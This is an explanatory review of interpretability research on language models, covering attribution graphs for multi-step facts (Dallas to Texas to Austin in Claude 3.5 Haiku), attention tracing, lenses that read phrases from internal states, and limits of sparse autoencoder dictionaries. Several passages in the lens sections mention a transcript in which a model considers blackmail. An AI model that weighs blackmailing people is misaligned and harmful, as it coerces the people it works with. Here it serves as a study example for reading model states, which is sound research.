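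A method that takes less compute matches latents between dictionaries that are already trained. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare decoder directions between successive layers, and with dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs in between. A close match in the previous layer's stream suggests that a feature persisted, and a match in an MLP output suggests that this layer added it. The method needs no text. Demou and colleagues cite earlier matching by Balagansky and colleagues as evidence that some features keep almost the same direction over many successive layers.

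A feature whose direction changes too much between two layers would count here as one feature that vanishes and another that appears. The share of latents that persist, appear or vanish therefore depends on how close a match has to be. A crosscoder allows for changes in direction, so it should find more persistence than a comparison of directions. Lindsey and colleagues give no percentages for these groups, only "most" or "many" latents.

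Named things appear in this work mainly as examples, such as the seven Copenhagen latents, the latent for American places and a latent for the Olympics. The Olympics latent comes from *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), which uses one dictionary for several layers. It responds to "Olympics" and "Olympian" and peaks in shallow layers, while latents for longer patterns, such as "more X than Y", peak deeper. A single distinctive word is enough to identify the Olympics, but the model must use attention to combine the words in "Golden Gate Bridge". The bridge's feature should therefore peak later, if it behaves like the other latents at all.

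## How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model might also represent Texas in an earlier layer before it reaches Austin, or it might have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look for Texas inside the model. A crosscoder shows in which layers a latent is strong but not which other latents activate it, so it is not enough to tell which route the model took.

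### Kobe Bryant in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tried a similar question on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the smallest of their three dictionaries. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the correct answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers. They ablated every active latent, one position at a time, and recorded how the logit of "Sacramento" changed relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative capital.

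Each ablation requires another run of the model. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, needs no separate run for each latent:

attribution = f × (d · g)

Here f is the latent's activation and d is its direction. The gradient g measures how the difference between the two logits responds to small changes in the middle layer's residual stream. The estimate would be exact if the rest of the model were linear. In the paper's case studies, attribution had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effect of ablation.

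The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers. The latents for these three would have been hard to find by activation strength, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active in the prompt and the California latent the 97th.

The researchers then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the expected answer is Boston). The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. If the California and Los Angeles latents accompanied any mention of Bryant, they should have mattered about equally for both questions.

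Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they compared "Sacramento" with other words, some of the top latents were about trivia questions or places in general. For some other prompts, they found latents only for the wording of the input or for the output, and none for intermediate steps.

All these latents also come from a single layer, so the experiment can't show that the Lakers latent led to the one for California. The same limit applies to the Golden Gate Bridge example. At "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest dictionary were the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases with "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Latents for the parts and the whole are all active halfway through Sonnet, and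 a dictionary for one layer can't show whether the parts activated the whole.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at one point, while a transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP layer. The transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using sparse latents in place of the layer's neurons. Researchers can then calculate from the weights how strongly one latent drives another in a later layer.

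Ameisen and colleagues use the cross-layer transcoder, the variant that reduced the chain of seven Copenhagen latents to layer 1. A latent that reads layer k has the activation

a = JumpReLU(e · x(k))

where e is its reading direction and JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The imitated output of the MLP layer at depth l adds up contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

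ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) lists the activations of all latents that read layer k, and the matrix W(k→l) contains the directions they write at layer l.

Replacing the real MLP outputs in every layer with these imitations gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy because errors in early layers affect all later ones. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of the test passages. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this figure as a weakness of the method, but it applies to the small model and not to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had up to 30 million latents.

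To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. They fix its attention weights and normalization factors at the values from the original model's run. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the copy's imitation of it. The corrected copy reproduces the original's activations exactly, but only because the researchers have added whatever was missing, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

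What they gain is that only the latents' own thresholds are still nonlinear. The total input to a latent t is a plain sum over everything earlier that affects it:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) adds up all paths from latent s to latent t through the fixed attention heads and the residual stream. With invented numbers, a Texas latent might receive 4 from latents for Dallas, 1 from latents for "state", 0.5 from the corrections and −0.5 from everything else. Its total input would be 5, and its activation would also be 5 if that input exceeds the threshold.

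In an attribution graph, each of these contributions is an arrow. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones because the transcoder doesn't explain what produced them. A researcher tracing an answer backward therefore can't go past an error node.

About a hundred latents are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes around nine tenths of the nodes, which leaves a graph that explains about 20 percent less of the model's behavior. The researchers then sort the remaining latents by hand into groups with similar meanings.

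### Texas between Dallas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku correctly completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin".

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital", which promotes names of capitals as the next word. Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin" latents, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps and also uses the shortcut.

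Attribution graphs often contain both a direct and an indirect route to the same node. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counted such patterns across many graphs and found this one far more often than chance would predict. But the method may produce some of the direct arrows. As the Copenhagen example showed, a graph built from cross-layer latents can skip steps that the model takes one at a time. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin might therefore represent a memorized association, or it might be a second trace of the route through Texas.

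To check the graph against Haiku itself, the researchers inhibited one group of latents at a time by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values. They had chosen the groups and labels beforehand. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened those for Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas latents. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals.

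Some of this agreement is automatic. The procedure holds activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the intervention's direct effects, so any change there has to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't constrain in this way.

A negative multiple is also a stronger intervention than an ablation, because it removes the signal for Dallas and then pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The results show that the route through Texas can change the answer, but they don't measure how much of Haiku's usual preference for "Austin" comes from that route.

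The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from swapping one state for another. The researchers traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found corresponding latents for Oakland, California and "say Sacramento". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Any memorized link from Dallas to Austin was too weak to prevent this. The researchers also swapped in other places. Some of these were not US states and had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a state.

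The swap is stronger evidence for the first step, from city to state, than for a second step that looks up "the capital of Texas". The California latents might promote Sacramento along with Los Angeles and San Francisco, while the "say a capital" latents promote every capital. Sacramento would then score highest because both groups of latents promote it, as Italy did in the Colosseum example. The "say Austin" latents have thresholds, so they could in principle detect the combination of Texas and capital, but the swap would give the same result with or without such a detector.

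Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the selection is biased toward what their tools can detect. The Dallas example therefore doesn't show how often Haiku reaches an answer through an intermediate entity.

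### What decides where attention goes

An attribution graph can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the last word of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas", because the researchers take the attention weights from the original run.

The graph can leave out some of the ways a word affects the output. For example, given the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph contains a path to this output from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but it shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by steering attention toward the other words, which the graph doesn't show.

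Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Kamoda and colleagues had multiplied out the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer by tokens and positions, and Kamath and colleagues do the same with latents. Before the softmax, the score with which a head at position q attends to position k becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ) + remaining terms

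Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i at position q, gⱼ is the activation of latent j at position k, dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the double sum corresponds to one pair of latents, and the terms outside the sum involve constants and reconstruction errors.

The researchers also had to find out which heads carried the influence shown by each arrow in the graph. If two latents are many layers apart, information can take a huge number of routes through the heads in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced influence only between neighboring layers, where no chain of heads can form. This gave up the main advantage of transcoders, because steps through MLP layers are no longer linear.

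One example is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed only that the model copied the name. The new analysis shows that the copying heads respond to names in general and, more specifically, to latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already added to the position of "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt".

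To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally", but only from the calculation of the attention scores, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on less than half as many.

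Kamath and colleagues looked for an intermediate step in another example. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says "red". They expected the model to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One group of attention heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group does so if they don't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to the heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

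The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, also without clear signs that the model works out the result first. A question that would take a person two steps may therefore take the model only one, so researchers can't assume that the model represents an intermediate entity just because the question seems to require one.

Sometimes the analysis explains only part of the model's computation. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" latents. Moving these latents to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice, but error nodes largely obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

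The method also explains only the attention scores, not the attention weights. The softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a head may attend to "Dallas" because "Dallas" scores high or because everything else scores low. Researchers currently have to look by hand for effects that lower the other scores. The published examples don't include the Dallas prompt, so the reasons for its attention weights are still unknown.

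In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for the competition. They split each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and calculate how much every earlier component contributes along each pair. They then remove the most influential contributions until the attention weight, after the softmax, falls below a threshold. The method needs no replacement model or second prompt, and they have used it to trace a version of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B.

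Finding a cause is easier than interpreting it, though. The researchers had a language model describe the signals that attention heads respond to in sentences where someone gives an object to someone else. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia 160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also breaks attention scores into interpretable parts and measures how much of each score these parts leave unexplained.

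### The same question in open models

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the latents by hand, so their expectations may have influenced the simple diagram. Other researchers have automated parts of this. For Gemma 2 2B, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that keep its structure but change the places or other entities. These variants help to identify what each latent responds to.

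*ADAG* (2026) sorts and labels the groups automatically. One of its examples is the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the most likely first tokens of the answer after steering three of the groups.

| Steered group | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
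| "western state capitals" | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |

The first two rows resemble the results for Haiku. In the first, the model names the state instead of its capital. In the second, it shifts toward the capitals of other states, assuming "Oklahoma" is the start of "Oklahoma City". The third group is one of many that have labels about other states and their capitals but barely affect the answer. So a group can appear in the graph with a relevant-sounding label without mattering much.

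*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides evidence from a different method, activation patching, without using a dictionary. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," in which each city is followed by its country's capital. The model has to continue with "Ottawa", though the list never mentions Canada or any other country. With 20 example pairs, its accuracy was high.

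If the model represents the country as a separate step, that representation should also work for other kinds of question. To test this, the researchers took the output that attention heads produced on a list matching universities with their countries' telephone codes, and inserted it while the model processed a list matching cities with capitals. The model should name the country's capital if the inserted output contained only the country, but would be pushed toward a telephone code if the output already contained that answer.

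Two neighboring heads in layer 24 had the second effect. Before the patch, the capital of the inserted country usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands among possible next tokens. Afterward it was in the top ten in at least 73 percent of cases and first in more than 40 percent. The two heads also produced similar outputs for prompts about the same country, whatever the type of question. Heads in later layers then turned the country into the specific answer. Only a weaker and noisier form of this circuit appeared in the 2B version of Gemma 2.

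The patch replaced head outputs at the last position of the prompt, so it shows that these heads bring the country to that position, but it doesn't show that they computed it. MLP layers could have added "Canada" to the stream at "Oshawa" earlier, as they add facts to other names, and the heads could then have copied it. This would fit the graph for Haiku, in which the Texas latents stand in for MLP computation.

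### When models learn to chain facts

A model that has learned two facts separately doesn't automatically combine them. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a model needs to do so. They trained models from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, on facts about invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text contained every fact and some of the questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other combinations, and the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

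In the larger version, with 500 people and 20 relations, each additional fact multiplies the number of possible questions by twenty. The table shows the smallest tested training set with which a model answered at least 80 percent of the test questions correctly. Yao and colleagues tried only one size for two facts, so fewer questions might also have been enough.

| Facts to combine | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set | Share of all questions |
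|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy on questions that combined four facts jumped from 6.3 percent with a million training questions to 100 percent with two million. The main obstacle was the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the model learned to combine four facts from 20,000 questions. Teaching it easier questions first also considerably reduced the amount of data it needed, but mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped only a little.

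Probes on the model that could combine four facts detected the intermediate people in order, the first in shallow layers and later ones in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound which suggests that a transformer using this kind of lookup needs more layers as the chain gets longer. In the Dallas example, "Texas" likewise has to be in the residual stream before the layers that can turn a state into its capital. If the model identifies the state too late, it can fail to connect the two facts even though it has learned both.

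Dallas is probably an easy case for two reasons. Texts often mention it together with Texas, and questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital always use the same two relations. A two-fact question about the invented people could use any of 400 pairs of relations.

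## Telling "black hole" from "black coffee" inside a model

An attribution graph requires a trained dictionary for every layer and much sorting by hand. Translating the residual stream at one layer and position directly into words would be easier. Suppose a user asks a model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model may first represent "black hole", a phrase that appears in neither the question nor the answer. But "black hole" is two tokens, and the usual translation tools return only one token at a time.

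### Why the logit lens stops at "black"

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described on the forum LessWrong in 2020, treats an intermediate state as if it had already left the last layer. Researchers normalize the stream x and multiply it by the model's output matrix, which gives each token w the score

score(w) = u(w) · norm(x)

where u(w) is the row of the matrix for that token. Geva and colleagues did much the same when they found "Marvel" and "Stark" at the end of "Iron Man".

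The matrix has a row for "black" and a row for "hole", but none for "black hole". Adding the two rows doesn't help much, because the sum is the same for "hole black". The sum's score is also the two rows' separate scores added together, so a passage about a black dog digging a hole might score as high as one about a collapsed star. And since a model has to write "black" before it can write "hole", the lens may show only "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

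### The J-lens

The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in a middle layer as in the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the derivatives that describe how a small change to the stream at layer l and position t affects the final stream at that position and every later one. They average these derivatives over positions and a thousand passages of text:

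J(l) = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a state, the method multiplies it by the matrix J(l) and then proceeds as in the logit lens, the special case where J(l) changes nothing. Because of the averaging, a high score for a word means that the state tends to make the model output that word at some point in a typical context, not necessarily next.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers one question with "red" by way of the intermediate concept "Mars". On this question, the J-lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The J-lens also returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. On questions of this type, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit lens direction.

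The J-lens still has only one vector per token. For example, in a transcript where a model considers blackmail, the lens's top entries were "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". Extending the lens to phrases is awkward because the probability of "hole" depends on whether the model has already written "black", so researchers would have to generate the first token before computing a derivative for the second.

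### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

To give whole words and phrases their own vectors, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built the Template Lens. They drew up a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. They then averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where μ(w) is the average for word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how the states vary. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot whatever word comes next. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

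In the blackmail transcript, this lens returned "blackmail". Its vectors could also be used to change the model's answers. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven vector, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change. Across 126 questions, the J-lens performed much worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the Template Lens performed about equally well at every length.

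The Template Lens can find only what is on its list, and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model. It also sometimes returns the final answer too early, perhaps because it is fitted to the states that precede a word and not to measurements of what those states cause.

Their Oracle Lens doesn't use a list. One auxiliary model learns to turn any phrase into a vector like those of the Template Lens. A second model, the oracle, proposes several phrases for a given state, and training rewards it if a weighted sum of their vectors comes close to that state. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these sums explained 31 percent of the variance on average, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, one of the phrases was "blackmail him by revealing". The researchers also applied the lens while Haiku copied a sentence about a painting under instructions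 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge. They show the best of five readings for that example, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the lens would find the bridge.

### A vector from a sentence about Paris

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need almost no preparation. Researchers insert the state into another run of a language model and prompt the model to describe it. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar method to test words split into several tokens. The model can answer with a phrase of any length, but it may complete "black" with "hole" because the words often appear together, regardless of what the state contains. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the inserted information. These methods also don't produce a vector that researchers could use to test the description.

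The Concept Lens begins with the J-lens. It takes tokens such as "black" from the J-lens's top 100 and has the model complete each into a phrase of up to four tokens, with the original prompt in context. It keeps at most 25 phrases per layer.

To get a vector for "black hole", they have the model read an instruction to remember this concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They record the stream x(t) at positions in the text after the phrase, subtract the average μ(t) that they measured there with 300 other words, and form a weighted average:

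v = Σ a(t) (x(t) − μ(t))

The sentence about Paris is the same for every phrase, so the difference must come from what attention carried over from "black hole". Unlike a sum of output rows, v can depend on word order. For every other layer, the researchers calculate a vector that, according to the J-lens, has nearly the same effect on the final stream. They then rank the phrases and all single tokens together by how closely the direction of each one's effect matches that of the state.

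### How often the right phrase appears

Gong and colleagues tested five open models on 2,400 prompts, each describing a concept without naming it. The concepts are two to four tokens long. About 63 percent consist of several words, and the rest are single words that the tokenizer splits. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the right concept reached the top ten in at least one examined layer. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers.

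| Model | Layers examined | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–29 of 32 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6–44 of 48 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6–37 of 40 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8–59 of 64 | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34–75 of 80 | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |

The Template Lens does badly here mainly because its list of concepts is too short. The researchers rebuilt the list with 38,400 entries, three times the reported size of the original, and it still contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts tested. When they added the right concept to every method's candidates, the Template Lens succeeded in 68 to 81 percent of cases and the Concept Lens in 80 to 99 percent. The Concept Lens still had an advantage in this comparison, because it had to pick the right concept from only about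 25 other phrases per layer rather than from the whole list.

Gong and colleagues compared the Oracle Lens with the Concept Lens at only one layer of Qwen3.6 27B. The Oracle Lens's output mentioned the right concept for 2.2 percent of prompts, while the Concept Lens scored 1.1 percent with the J-lens and 2.8 percent with the R-lens. Concepts become readable in this model just after that layer, so the test hardly separates the methods. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing the Oracle Lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 hours for the Concept Lens once a J-lens exists. They did not measure Patchscopes or SelfIE on these prompts.

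The prompt might also explain much of a high rank for "black hole". Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. The researchers also ranked phrases by how likely the model was to write them, without using any intermediate state. When the right concept was among the candidates, this ranking put it in the top ten in 71 to 88 percent of cases. The Concept Lens did so in 85 to 98 percent, but it could place the concept there at any layer.

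A better test keeps the candidates and their vectors fixed and swaps only the state between paired prompts, which contain the same type of question about different concepts. The right concept was in the top ten in 61 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model, when the state came from its own prompt. This fell to between 1 and 10 percent with the state from the partner prompt, so the ranking does depend on the state.

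The success rate also depends on how the prompt words the question. When the researchers rephrased a subset of the prompts to ask for only the answer, the rate for Qwen3 14B was between 0.3 and 4 percent. They suggest that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. When it doesn't, no reading method can find the concept, though the model may still answer correctly by a direct association.

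### Phrases with the same first token

The most relevant test for telling "black hole" from "black coffee" uses 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. A pair counts as a success only if the state from each prompt matches that prompt's concept better than the other concept in the pair. The phrase vectors succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. The first token alone can't succeed on any, since it gives both concepts the same score.

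Telling "black hole" from "black coffee" is a fairly weak test of whole-phrase representation, because a state that carried "black" and "hole" separately would also match "black hole" better. Averaging the output directions of a phrase's tokens separated 17 of the 25 pairs that the phrase vectors separated in Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 of 26 in Qwen3.6 27B. The remaining pairs are better evidence that the vectors contain more than a list of tokens. A harder test would compare a prompt about a black hole with one that mentions a black object and a hole.

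### Exchanging one phrase for another

Gong and colleagues also used the vectors to change the models' answers. If c is the direction for the original concept and d the direction for its partner, both of length 1, the new state is

x′ = x − (x · c)c + βd

They removed the first concept from the last 12 positions of the prompt and added the second at the last few positions, in a fixed set of layers. They set the strength β to the size of the component along d in the partner prompt, rather than searching for a value that worked. This intervention is much more natural than the earlier one on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which researchers clamped at ten times its observed maximum.

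An exchange counted as clean if the partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it. With the J-lens version, this happened in 59 percent of trials in Llama 3.3 70B, 38 to 44 percent in the three smallest models, and 16 percent in Qwen3.6 27B. With random directions of matched strength, it happened in at most 1.6 percent. Removing the original concept without adding the other often suppressed the original answer, but brought up the partner's answer in only about 4 to 5 percent of trials.

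The Template Lens scored between 1 and 10 percent, although its vectors had worked well in Anthropic's own tests. This may be because the inverse matrix in its formula makes the vectors good for reading a concept but poor for writing one at this strength. Reaching the top ten is also a weaker result than the one from swapping Texas for California, after which Haiku actually answered "Sacramento".

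By the time the model processes the text about Paris, its MLP layers may have added facts to the phrase "black hole", so the phrase's vector could already contain "event horizon". The exchange therefore doesn't show that the model first identified a black hole and then retrieved its boundary. Using the same vector with many different questions would test whether the vector already contained such facts.

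### One direction or a combination

Suppose a model has no feature for black holes, only three features at right angles to each other for "astronomical object", "extreme gravity" and "traps light". The vector for "black hole" would be their sum. Its cosine would be 1 with a state that has all three features, 0.82 with a state for a neutron star, which has only the first two, and 0 with a state for black coffee. Adding the vector to the stream would be the same as adding the three features. The vector would therefore pass every test here even though the model had no dedicated direction for "black hole". In Claude 3 Sonnet, latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, bridges in general and landmarks were active at the same token, so a vector for "Golden Gate Bridge" could well be a mixture too.

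A vector can identify a concept almost perfectly and still point some way from the direction that a lens assigns to that concept. Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words into pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived vectors from the pieces. The closest of the 500 J-lens directions belonged to the right word in 98 to 99.8 percent of cases. But with the R-lens in three of the models, the median cosine between a vector's effect on the final stream and the word's own output direction was only 0.35 to 0.45.

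Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a small part of a representation can be enough to control what a model says. They recorded Sonnet's state just before it answered a request to talk about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and approximated the result with a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped these sums between concepts, the new concept entered the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the representation at equal strength. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), likens the small part to the brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately.

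To find out whether "black hole" has its own direction, researchers would have to split the phrase's vector into parts and intervene on each one. If removing the parts for "extreme gravity" and "traps light" left the model's answers about black holes intact, a dedicated direction would be the more likely explanation. Dictionary latents are the obvious parts to try, provided the model itself uses them as units.

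## Tests of whether dictionary latents are the model's own units

Training a dictionary always produces a list of latents, whether or not the model computes with the same units. The Golden Gate Bridge latent activates for the bridge and can make Claude 3 Sonnet write about it. Sonnet might still compute only with broader features such as "bridge", "landmark" and "San Francisco". In that case, dictionary training would have combined them into one latent because one active latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than several.

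### Splitting the Einstein latent

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. The sparsity penalty gives a reason to doubt that a large enough dictionary would be such a set, as researchers had hoped, because it favors having fewer latents active. For example, a small dictionary can describe circles, squares and triangles in red, green and blue with three latents for colors and three for shapes, two of which are active for each figure. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, such as "blue square", with only one active for each figure.

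Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a finished dictionary instead of on activations. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. The second was trained to rebuild each of the first dictionary's directions from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

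The parts resemble latents that a smaller dictionary learns directly from activations. In the New York City example from Templeton and colleagues, broader features could substitute for a missing latent. Here the dictionary has a latent for Einstein, but the parts are still visible in that latent's direction.

That doesn't prove that the model has no unit for Einstein. Across the dictionary, the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance of the directions. Suppose the Einstein direction has length 1 and consists of

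0.5 × "scientist" + 0.4 × "Germany" + 0.4 × "famous person" + 0.66 × rest

with all four at right angles. The three named parts make up 57 percent of its squared length, yet the rest could be what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck. Related features also tend to have overlapping directions, so even a feature that the model treats as a single unit might lean toward "scientist". Shi and colleagues add that the decomposition uses only the dictionary's weights, without any test on activations or any intervention.

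Leask and colleagues also tested whether small dictionaries are complete by adding latents from larger ones. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary, such as one for "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary must have lacked some information altogether.

They recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, rather than concluding that dictionaries are useless. They studied only two models and no dictionary as large as Sonnet's. In a control that supports the dictionaries, they trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each from different random starting points, and 94 percent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions. But a bundle that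 the penalty favors could also reappear in every run with the same penalty and size.

The evidence would be more convincing if the number of units didn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to this by decomposing the weights of a four-layer language model instead of its activations. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they used for comparison, the number of live latents grew with the dictionary. However, a targeted search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

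### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also leave a hole in a general latent. Let u be the direction for "bridge" and v the direction for whatever is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, both of length 1 and at right angles. The stream is u in a text about any other bridge and u + v in a text about this one. A dictionary could describe this in two ways:

- Separate latents: one latent reads and writes u, and the other reads and writes v. Both are active for the Golden Gate Bridge.
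- Absorption: the general latent reads u − v and writes u. The specific latent reads v and writes u + v.

With absorption, the general latent's reading for the Golden Gate Bridge is (u − v) · (u + v) = 0, so it does not activate, and the specific latent writes both directions. The dictionary with absorption and the one with separate latents both reconstruct the stream perfectly. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used is 2λ with separate latents and 1.41λ with absorption. For other bridges, it is the same either way. Training therefore favors a "bridge" latent that responds to every bridge except the Golden Gate Bridge. The examples that activate this latent most strongly would all show bridges, so a researcher who looked only at those would not notice the exception.

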